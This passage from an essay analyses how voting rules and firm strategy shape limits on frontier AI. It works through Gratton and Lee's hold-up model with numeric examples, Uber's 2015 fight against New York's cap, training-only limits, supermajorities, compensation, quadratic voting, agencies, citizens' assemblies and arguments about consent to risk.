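4. The firm sets its price, and people buy either its product or an ordinary alternative.

The first vote makes no difference, because a majority at the third stage can repeal whatever passed at the first. The firm therefore cares only about what voters will want once the technology exists. The model includes no lobbying or deception.

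Gratton and Lee think this order of events suits AI, because governments have mostly regulated it after a breakthrough had made new risks obvious.

### Why a firm might build the worse technology

Suppose avoiding the harm is worth $5 to each voter and the firm can choose between two technologies. Technology A costs $10 a unit without regulation and $12 with it. Technology B costs $11 without regulation and $20 with it, so it is more expensive in both cases.

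If the firm passes its whole cost increase on to customers, regulating A raises the price by $2 and removes $5 of harm, so every voter wants it. Regulating B also removes $5 of harm but raises the price by $9, so a regular customer would be $4 worse off and votes against it. People who don't buy the product still want regulation, because they suffer the harm and wouldn't pay the higher price. The firm builds B if its customers can outvote the non-customers.

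Firms don't always pass on the whole of a cost increase, so the example needs checking against the paper's pricing rule. If D(p) is the share of voters who buy at price p, the most profitable price is

p = c + D(p)/|D′(p)|

where c is the unit cost and |D′(p)| is the share of voters who stop buying when the price rises by a dollar. The firm passes on the full cost increase only if this ratio is the same at every price. That is true, for example, if everyone would pay at least $25 for the product and the share willing to pay more than p is e^(−(p−25)/20). The firm then always charges $20 more than its cost.

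| Technology | Cost | Price | Voters who buy | Profit per 100 voters, before research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unregulated | $10 | $30 | 78% | $1,558 |
| A, regulated | $12 | $32 | 70% | $1,409 |
| B, unregulated | $11 | $31 | 74% | $1,482 |
| B, regulated | $20 | $40 | 47% | $945 |

The firm would most like to sell A without regulation, but voters would regulate A, and the firm would then make $1,409. With B, 58% of voters oppose regulation and the firm makes $1,482, so it builds B.

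The 58% are the voters who would still buy B if it cost $5 more. The firm needs more than a bare majority of voters as customers, because someone who values the product at $33 gains only $2 by buying it at $31 and would give it up to avoid $5 of harm.

The result also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If it were a straight line, the firm would pass on only half of any cost increase. Regulating B would then raise the price by $4.50, which is less than the harm, so every voter would support regulation. To avoid being regulated, the firm would need a technology that cost at least $21 to run under regulation.

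Compared with A under regulation, B leaves 100 voters about $430 worse off in total and the firm about $70 better off. Everyone, including the firm, would prefer unregulated A to B, because the price would be a dollar lower and the harm the same. But voters can't credibly promise to leave A unregulated, because once the firm had built it, every voter would gain by regulating it.

Gratton and Lee compare their results with what a majority would choose if it could bind itself, which isn't necessarily the social optimum. They acknowledge that the firm and the minority who oppose regulation may gain more than the majority loses. Where owners take half of AI's benefits and the majority's limit is much too strict, a hold-up could therefore bring the result closer to the social optimum, though it would waste resources if the firm had to build an inferior product first.

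### Pass-through, market share and markup

Economists usually expect large firms to turn market power into political power by spending money. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, found large and lasting increases in lobbying after mergers. In the hold-up model, three features of the market directly give a firm power over regulation.

Pass-through, the share of a cost increase that reaches customers as a higher price, determines whether regulation hurts customers enough to change their votes. Market share determines how many voters it hurts. Markup, the gap between price and cost, determines whether the firm can afford to choose a technology for political reasons, because a firm that barely covered its costs with technology A would go bankrupt with B.

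A common assumption about demand is that a 1% price increase always loses the firm the same percentage of its customers. The price is then c/(1 − L), where c is marginal cost and L is the Lerner index, the share of the price that is markup. L therefore also determines pass-through. Each extra dollar of marginal cost raises the price by $1.25 if L is 20% and by $2 if L is 50%. Gratton and Lee conclude that a firm can avoid regulation if its Lerner index, market share and profit are high enough.

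Competition weakens this power. Suppose several similar firms could escape regulation only if all of them built B. If one built A instead, voters would regulate, and that firm would take the market from rivals with B's higher costs. The firms could prevent this by agreeing on an industry standard that allows only B. Gratton and Lee call such an arrangement a "political cartel" and want antitrust authorities to watch for it, since current law is mainly aimed at standards that raise prices or keep out competitors.

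A firm can also build its product so that regulation makes it worse or unavailable, not just more expensive. Apple warned that letting rival app stores onto iPhones would weaken security. Gratton and Lee say it is hard to know whether this is true, but a firm in Apple's position could gain from designing its system so that rival app stores would weaken security.

### Would a tax or an expert agency get round the problem?

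A tax looks promising because it can leave the price unchanged. Suppose the government charges the firm $5 per voter whenever the firm causes the harm, and shares the money equally among voters. The charge is fixed, so it doesn't affect the firm's best price.

With B, the firm would rather pay the tax than run the technology cleanly, because it keeps $982 per 100 voters if it pays and $945 if it runs cleanly. The price stays at $31 and each voter gets $5 back, so everyone supports the tax. B therefore protects the firm from a ban but not from this tax.

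The firm could respond with technology C, which costs $11 unregulated and $17 regulated. Producing cleanly would then leave it $1,098, so it would do that to avoid the levy. The price would rise by $6, the levy would raise no revenue to share, and the same 58% would vote against it. Gratton and Lee therefore find that taxes weaken the firm's power but don't eliminate it.

Their result covers levies large enough to compensate voters in full. In this example, a smaller levy would work better. The firm would rather pay $3.80 a voter than produce C cleanly, and voters would prefer $3.80 to nothing. Paying it would leave the firm with about $1,100, so it would do better to build A and accept regulation. To set such a levy, voters would need to know the firm's costs quite precisely, and they rarely do.

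Handing the decision to an expert agency doesn't help if a simple majority can abolish the agency or change its instructions. The firm builds B, and the majority then stops the agency from regulating it. Letting the firm regulate itself fails for the opposite reason. Voters might offer this to get the cheaper A, but the firm knows they would withdraw the offer once A existed.

Giving voters shares in the firm would make them even less willing to limit it, because a limit would reduce their profits as well as make them pay more. The public stakes in AI companies that politicians proposed in 2026 could therefore bring an overly strict majority closer to the social optimum, but they could also help a firm escape a limit that was about right.

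Gratton and Lee warn that frustrated voters may turn to a populist who promises to regulate whatever happens, or want the government to take over the firm. The promise is more effective if the populist is likely to stay in power for a long time, because otherwise the firm can build B and wait for its customers to vote him out. This gives voters a reason to tolerate a leader with authoritarian tendencies.

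### When more information backfires

The model so far assumes that voters know what regulation would cost. Suppose instead that they know A costs $10 to run, but only the firm knows whether regulation would raise that to $12 or $20. If voters think $20 is likely enough, a majority will vote not to regulate A.

Suppose the true figure is $12 and a law forces the firm to disclose it. Disclosure helps voters if the firm has no alternative like B, because they then regulate A, and customers pay $2 more but avoid $5 of harm. But if the firm can build B, it does so, and disclosure hurts voters because customers pay $31 instead of $30 and still suffer the harm.

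In the example, only the firm knows how much it would cost to comply. AI laboratories likewise know much better than voters how far a given safety rule would slow them down or raise their prices. Gratton and Lee suggest that newer technologies such as AI are less transparent in this way, which makes it easier for a firm to avoid regulation without making its product worse. The example is no objection to incident reports or independent safety tests, since these give voters information about the harm rather than the cost of complying.

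### What Uber's customers did

The paper's main example is Uber. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, supported capping the company's growth while the city studied traffic. Fortune (2015) reported that Uber added a "de Blasio" tab to its app showing how long riders might wait under the cap. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the tab showed waits of 25 minutes, and Uber also ran television advertisements and held rallies with riders and drivers.

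De Blasio dropped the proposal that July. About 21,000 vehicles were working with Uber at the time, and by the end of 2018 there were about 77,000, according to City & State New York.

Uber used its customers this way deliberately. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor, thought Uber's plan was that if enough people cared about the service "and they vote", the company could get the regulations changed (NYU Stern, *Prof. Aswath Damodaran's on taxi regulations and Uber's business practices*, 2014). Mark MacGann, a former Uber lobbyist, later told the European Parliament that "we weaponized our customers", according to ICIJ's *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament*. Uber replied that it makes no excuses for its past and has changed since 2017.

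Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* points out that Uber could also email all its customers to ask them to sign a petition, because they had to give an email address to use the app. Chatbot companies can do the same with their account holders.

Uber's case only partly fits the theory. Uber used the tab to show customers what they would lose under regulation, which is the kind of campaign Gratton and Lee expect from a firm with this power. But Uber also used ordinary political pressure, and the state's governor and members of the city council opposed the cap. There is also no sign that Uber chose a less efficient technology for political reasons, and rapid growth was good for its business anyway.

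Its victory didn't last either. *City Council Passes Cap on For-Hire Vehicles* (De La Hoz, 2018) reports that in August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 for measures including a temporary cap on new licences for hired vehicles. By then, New York had more than 100,000 such vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015. Arun Sundararajan, a New York University professor quoted by Pulse Kenya, thought the cap would do less damage this time because the companies had already put so many cars on the road. Riders therefore had less reason to fight it.

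### Do AI companies have enough customers?

Most American adults still want more AI regulation, so a hold-up by AI companies can't explain why Congress has passed no limit on frontier AI. A hold-up could still matter later, if voters come to depend on a product that a limit would take away.

ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users live all over the world, but a firm needs a majority of voters in the country that would regulate it. Even if the half of Americans who call AI good for them personally all used the same company's product, some would care more about preventing harm than about the product. In the Annenberg survey, which is more direct evidence, heavy users of AI were only slightly less likely than non-users to think the government had done too little.

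One reason may be that the proposed safety rules look more like regulating A than B. Suppose a company spends $30 a year to serve a user, and a safety standard raises all its costs by 20%. If the company passed on the full increase, the user would pay $6 more a year. She would oppose the standard only if she thought preventing the harm was worth less than that to her. A rule that no existing model could satisfy would be much more like regulating B, because she would lose the product.

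Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to a rival in minutes, so a company that faced a costly rule alone would lose customers if it raised its price. If the rule applied to every developer, prices could rise across the industry, but a company that found a cheaper way to comply would win customers from the rest. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its models easy to regulate, unless they all agree not to.

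A hospital that has built its scheduling, records and staff training around one model can't easily switch to another. There seems to be no good measure of these switching costs for frontier AI, and they probably differ a great deal between a private user and a large organisation. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to make their products hard to leave, so dependence alone wouldn't show that an AI company was trying to avoid regulation.

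If workplaces depend on AI, a strict limit could harm people who never chose to use it, such as patients at a hospital it disrupts or employees whose payroll system it interrupts. Governments can also become dependent. American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* argues that a company gains political power when households and governments rely on its products, even if it never lobbies. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments and central banks designed the bank rescues themselves, often against the wishes of individual banks, because they feared the financial system would collapse.

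Unlike in political hold-up, officials in that case protected the banks to prevent a collapse, not because most voters had asked them to. An AI company whose models ran tax offices and military logistics might likewise avoid a strict limit that most voters still wanted.

### Keeping today's models and limiting the next one

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the obstacles he lists are technical, such as chips spreading to places where nobody can track them, but he also expects dependence on AI to make restraint politically harder.

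As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, people can more easily see what they would immediately lose by restraining it, even if continuing is more dangerous. Investors will have spent large sums on data centres, expecting AI to keep improving. People may also support further development because AI has helped with medical research or become a companion to them, or because companies promise such benefits. Barnett considers this dependence difficult to reverse, but thinks governments could reverse the companies' political influence. He adds that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI instead. His paper contains no data on how dependent people are, so it doesn't show how large this risk is.

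His answer to the problem is to limit training rather than use. Under the plan he analyses, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing but let people keep using today's models, provided these aren't catastrophically dangerous. Training and use are fairly easy to separate at present, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while only a few are needed to run it afterwards.

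This distinction greatly weakens the hold-up argument. In Gratton and Lee's model, the harm comes from making the product that customers use, so banning the harm raises the product's price. If the feared harm comes from developing the next AI model, a limit on development can prevent it while users keep their current chatbot, which costs no more to run. New York's 2018 cap similarly restricted new licences and left existing cars on the road. The votes on nuclear power also suggest that people give up future plants more readily than working ones.

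A training limit could still leave users worse off. They would miss the improvements a better model might have brought, and existing services might become more expensive. If the investors who now subsidise those services are mainly betting on future models, a ban on training such models could end the subsidy. A company that wanted its customers to oppose the limit could then truthfully tell them that their prices would go up.

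The separation also no longer holds if the model already in use is dangerous. Governments would have to monitor or restrict how people use it, and Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove that a developer had deleted every copy. If millions of people relied on that model at work, regulating it would be much more like regulating B.

Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before such a model exists, for example by tracking chips and requiring developers to report what their systems can do. Early action would help with the technical obstacles but wouldn't solve the political one, because a majority that came to depend on a later model could repeal the limit as easily as an earlier majority passed it.

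## Would a different voting rule set a better limit?

If a simple majority can repeal any limit that a simple majority has passed, an obvious remedy is to require a supermajority. Economists have proposed this rule and several others, but with different aims, because they disagree about what is wrong with majority voting. Most of their proposals also take the electorate as given, and it excludes many of the people frontier AI could harm.

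### People who have no vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and more than a fifth of them are under 18. Future generations can't vote anywhere. Alesina and Passarelli leave them out of their model and note that future people influence a vote only through the altruism of people alive now. Children probably have more influence than foreigners, because their parents vote partly on their behalf.

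Suppose that AI at level x harms the society of 100 people by 80x, as before, and also harms people abroad by 20x. The social optimum drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Voters who share the benefit equally still choose 0.6, which is now too loose.

If owners take 20% of the benefit, though, the majority chooses 0.5, which is right. If they take 50%, the majority chooses 0.2, which is right if the harm abroad is as large as the harm at home. The two errors cancel when outsiders' share of the harm equals the owners' share of the benefit. Nobody has measured outsiders' share of the harm from frontier AI either.

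This example ignores the fact that outsiders also gain from AI. People all over the world use ChatGPT, and a child may live longer because of a medicine AI helped to find. If people abroad received benefits and harms in the same proportion as the 100 do, the optimum would stay at 0.6. Leaving them out makes the limit too loose only if they receive a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

Extinction is an unusual case because the voters would die too. In Jones's model, the average American accepts an annual risk of up to 1.7% if AI raises her consumption by 10% a year. Someone abroad who consumes half as much and would gain 3% a year from AI accepts up to 1.2%. At a risk of 1.5%, the average American would vote to go ahead and the person abroad would refuse.

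Counting future generations changes the result far more. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10^16 people who the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates could still live on Earth raises the figure to 10 billion. Almost any measurable risk would then be too high, whatever today's voters wanted. Häggström considers this argument an impractical detour because the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act.

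### Protecting a minority of producers

Alesina and Passarelli suggest that when the median voter's limit is too strict, the people it restricts most should have some power to block it. Constitutions often do this by requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds or four-fifths of the votes. The reasoning is that voters err by ignoring the burden a limit places on other people.

Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Erik, whose favourite points are 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, choose 4 by simple majority, but the best limit is 5. Suppose there is no limit yet, so the present policy is 10, and a limit needs four of the five votes to pass. Erik prefers 10, so Dev's vote is essential. Dev is as far from 4 as from 10, so he has no reason to support 4, but he would vote for 5.

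The rule does harm if a limit of 3 is already in force, because moving it to 5 also takes four votes, and Ana and Ben both refuse. Alesina and Passarelli warn that a supermajority rule gives a veto to low polluters as well as high ones.

A supermajority rule protects a minority, such as the owners of frontier AI, only if the minority is large enough to block a proposal. Five owners among 100 people could block one only if the threshold were above 95%.

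The alternative is to give each voter in the minority more votes. Suppose a bad limit hurts Erik four times as much as it hurts the others, which makes the best limit about 6.9. If he has three votes, Dev becomes the deciding voter and the result is 7. But if Ana has four times as much at stake instead, the best limit is 3.5, and Erik's extra votes make the result much worse. Whoever assigns the votes has to know who stands to lose the most, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own losses.

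Extra votes also work well only if somebody wants a moderate limit. In the society of 100, when five owners take half of the benefit, the other 95 people want a limit of 0.2 and the owners want about 0.96. If each owner had twenty votes, the owners would outvote the others by 100 to 95, and the limit would go from much too strict to almost none. Alesina and Passarelli call the practical problems of such schemes "extremely severe".

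### Making a limit hard to repeal

Gratton and Lee also recommend supermajorities, but their aim is to protect a limit from later repeal. In the earlier example from their model, the firm built the inferior technology B because 58% of voters would then oppose regulating it.

Suppose voters pass the regulation in advance, and both passing and repealing it take two-thirds of the vote. The firm can't get support for repeal from 58% to two-thirds, so it builds the better technology, A. Customers pay $32 and nobody suffers the harm, whereas with B they would have paid $31 and everyone would have suffered $5 of harm. All the voters prefer the outcome with A, so the law passes easily.

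More generally, the threshold has to be higher than the largest share of voters the firm can profitably turn against the law, and lower than the share who want the law in advance. In the example, 55% would be too low. In the United States, two-thirds might be too high, because only about two-thirds of the public wants more regulation of AI. A constitutional amendment would be harder still, since three-quarters of the states have to ratify it.

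Gratton and Lee find that if no threshold works, voters may do better to commit not to regulate. If that commitment were almost impossible to break, the firm could build A, which everyone prefers to B, without fear of regulation.

Gratton and Lee assume a law that is hard to pass is equally hard to undo, but that isn't always true. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, but President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

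Both pairs of economists favor supermajority rules because such rules protect whatever policy is already in place. Alesina and Passarelli judge a limit by the sum of everyone's gains and losses, and they worry about the majority passing one, so they want a limit to be harder to pass. Gratton and Lee judge a limit by what the majority would choose if it could bind itself, and they worry that the firm's customers will later repeal it. In their model, the error comes from the firm rather than the voters.

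The United States has no binding federal limit on frontier AI, so the Senate's 60-vote requirement, a supermajority rule, currently protects the absence of one. A constitution could instead let a simple majority pass a limit and require two-thirds to repeal it. That would deal with Gratton and Lee's problem but worsen Alesina and Passarelli's, because a majority that chose 0.2 could lock it in. It would also lock in any mistake about how dangerous AI is, and current estimates are very rough.

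### Paying producers to accept a limit

A government could also let the majority choose any limit, provided the majority compensates the owners for their losses. Suppose again that five owners take half of the benefit, that no harm goes abroad and that there is no limit yet. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.6 makes the other 95 people better off by 22.8 and the owners worse off by 6.8, so the 95 can pay the owners and still gain 16. Tightening it further to 0.2 would bring the 95 another 7.6 but require another 23.6 in compensation, so they stop at 0.6, which is the optimum.

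Like a supermajority, this remedy assumes that voters ignore other people's losses, but it doesn't give anyone a veto. Germany used it for another feared technology, nuclear power, in 2021, when the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over the early closure of their plants.

Paying a company to stop endangering people reverses Pigou's idea that whoever causes a harm should pay for it, and many people would object. A firm that expects compensation also has a reason to build more before the law takes effect and to overstate its expected losses. Compensation could also be very expensive. If a limit halved the value of a company worth $2 trillion, the figure the press has used for Anthropic's share sale, full compensation would be $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American.

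### Letting people show how much they care

Quadratic voting is designed to measure people's stakes through the vote itself. Each voter has a budget of credits and can cast several votes on one question, but n votes use n² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. Because each additional vote uses more credits than the last, someone who cares twice as much casts about twice as many votes. The economists Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl showed in 2018 that, under certain assumptions, the result approaches the efficient one as the number of voters grows.

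Suppose the society of 100 has to choose between 0.2 and 0.6. The looser limit would leave each of the 95 non-owners 0.08 worse off and each of the five owners 4.72 better off, a gain 59 times as large as each non-owner's loss. If each non-owner buys one vote, each owner buys 59, and 0.6 wins by 295 votes to 95.

People could also cheat. In the example, an owner spends 3,481 credits on 59 votes, but 59 employees who each buy one vote for her spend only 59 credits in total. If people buy votes with money, the rich have an advantage, because a dollar means less to them. Giving everyone the same number of credits avoids that but makes it harder for people to express a very large stake. When Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills in 2019, each had 100 tokens, so they could cast at most ten votes on any one bill.

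Quadratic voting assumes that people know their own interests and that the flaw in the ordinary ballot is that it ignores how strong those interests are. It doesn't correct mistakes about AI, so voters who greatly exaggerate the danger or the benefits will buy more votes. It also gives no influence to people who can't vote.

The table compares these rules when five owners take half the benefit. In the last column, AI does as much harm abroad as at home.

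| Rule | Level chosen | Net value, no harm abroad | Net value, equal harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 20 | −60 |
| Simple majority, or two-thirds | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Twenty votes for each owner | 0.96 | 23 | −54 |
| Full compensation, or ideal quadratic voting | 0.6 | 36 | −12 |

Compensation and quadratic voting give the best possible result if all the harm falls within the country. If people abroad suffer as much as the voters do, a simple majority sets the best limit, and compensation and quadratic voting both give a result worse than a ban. A country that protects its producers from an overly strict majority should therefore also protect people abroad, for example by making developers pay for damage they do there.

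### Leaving it to an agency

Delegation to an independent agency assumes that voters make mistakes, either because they know too little or because they can't keep to a decision. Callander points out that an American agency is partly protected from political pressure because the Senate's filibuster makes it hard to change the agency's powers. He also wants Congress to consider who should staff the agency, since lawyers, economists and engineers would regulate AI differently.

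Gratton and Lee argue that protection from repeal isn't enough. Suppose the law tells the agency to maximise the total surplus of customers and the firm, minus the harm. Once the firm has built technology B, regulating it would cost customers and the firm about $1,070 per 100 voters and prevent only $500 of harm, so the agency wouldn't regulate it. The firm knows this and builds B. To deter the firm, the agency would have to be willing to regulate B even though this would be a bad decision once B existed. Gratton and Lee compare this to the economist Kenneth Rogoff's case for appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does.

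An agency this strict could easily place too tight a limit on a technology whose costs the firm hadn't deliberately inflated. The opposite danger is capture, in which the industry controls its regulator and the firms' errors replace the voters'. Five companies can follow all of an agency's decisions, which most voters will ignore.

Experts can also make honest mistakes. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose an agency puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but a voter thinks there is a 1% chance that its analysis is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be one in a hundred. She should then put the total risk at about one in 10,000, a hundred times the agency's figure.

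Some of the choices aren't technical. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe how governments leave the details of AI rules to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will follow the standards. (Clark works at Anthropic.) Such bodies did well with steamboat boilers in the nineteenth century because everyone shared the goal of preventing explosions. People disagree about how much risk to accept in return for faster progress in AI, and Hadfield and Clark call it a "democratic deficit" when private experts decide this. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly objects that AI technologists are setting the thresholds for acceptable risk without democratic deliberation.

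Hadfield and Clark would have governments set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one, unlike in Ball's voluntary scheme. Elected politicians would then choose the level of risk, and experts would choose the methods. But developers would pay their own regulators, so the government would have to check that the regulators didn't compete by being lenient.

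### Leaving it to citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is another way to delegate. The case for it depends on voters erring mainly because they have little reason to learn about AI. An assembly member has much more reason to learn, since she may be one of 100 people voting rather than one of 200 million.

But better information doesn't change people's interests. An assembly drawn at random from the society of 100 would contain about 5% owners. If the owners took half of the benefit, a perfectly informed majority of its members would still choose 0.2. Alesina and Passarelli cite research suggesting that giving people unequal chances of selection would distort decisions less than giving them unequal numbers of votes. An assembly could therefore draw more members from groups with more at stake. It could also include foreigners, which a national electorate can't easily do. In 2021 the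 organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose about 100 people by lottery from around the world.

A small body is also easier to influence, because a company needs to win over only 51 people. One safeguard is to let the assembly propose a limit and the whole electorate vote on it. Ireland did this with abortion, when an assembly of 99 citizens made recommendations before the 2018 referendum. The final vote also lets people who weren't in the assembly reject its proposal.

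### Does it matter who agreed to the risk?

Some philosophers think it can be wrong to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, even if the risk is worth taking on balance. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and who asks his passengers first. Sam Altman, by contrast, has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking, Häggström writes. He thinks going ahead without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice even if no catastrophe follows, since AI would transform everyone's work and life.

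The main reply, which Häggström takes from Hansson, is that requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto. *Risk Ethics* raises the same problem for theories that base morality on an agreement between all members of society. Nobody could build an airport if each person living under a flight path could forbid it. Hansson adds that a weaker requirement should not be called informed consent, because it removes people's right to opt out.

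Häggström accepts that individual consent is unworkable and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thought neither condition was met in 2025. AI became an election issue in 2026, but largely because of data centres.

Collective consent would have to cover the total risk from all models, not just the risk from one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of human extinction of up to 2% in return for what AI might bring. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them.

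A vote can also give consent only for the people who took part. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. By that principle, an American majority can't accept a global risk for Brazilians. But a ban can harm people without their consent too, such as patients who die of a disease that AI would have cured.

Concern for consent also counts against some of the remedies. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which asks whether a superintelligent AI could have authority over people, draws on the philosophers Daniel Viehoff and Thomas Christiano. Viehoff denies that knowing more gives experts a right to rule. Christiano thinks institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. Giving an owner twenty votes fails Christiano's test, however efficient the result. An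 agency passes more easily if voters chose its goals and can still change them, but Gratton and Lee want to restrict that power.

Hansson's own solution, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, rests on a right not to be exposed to risk rather than on a vote. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this test, because drivers endanger one another and all of them can use the roads. Frontier AI would have trouble meeting it for a Brazilian farmer who rarely uses AI, owns no shares in it and exposes nobody in California to a similar danger. To meet the test, the developers would have to make the farmer better off, which a vote alone wouldn't do.
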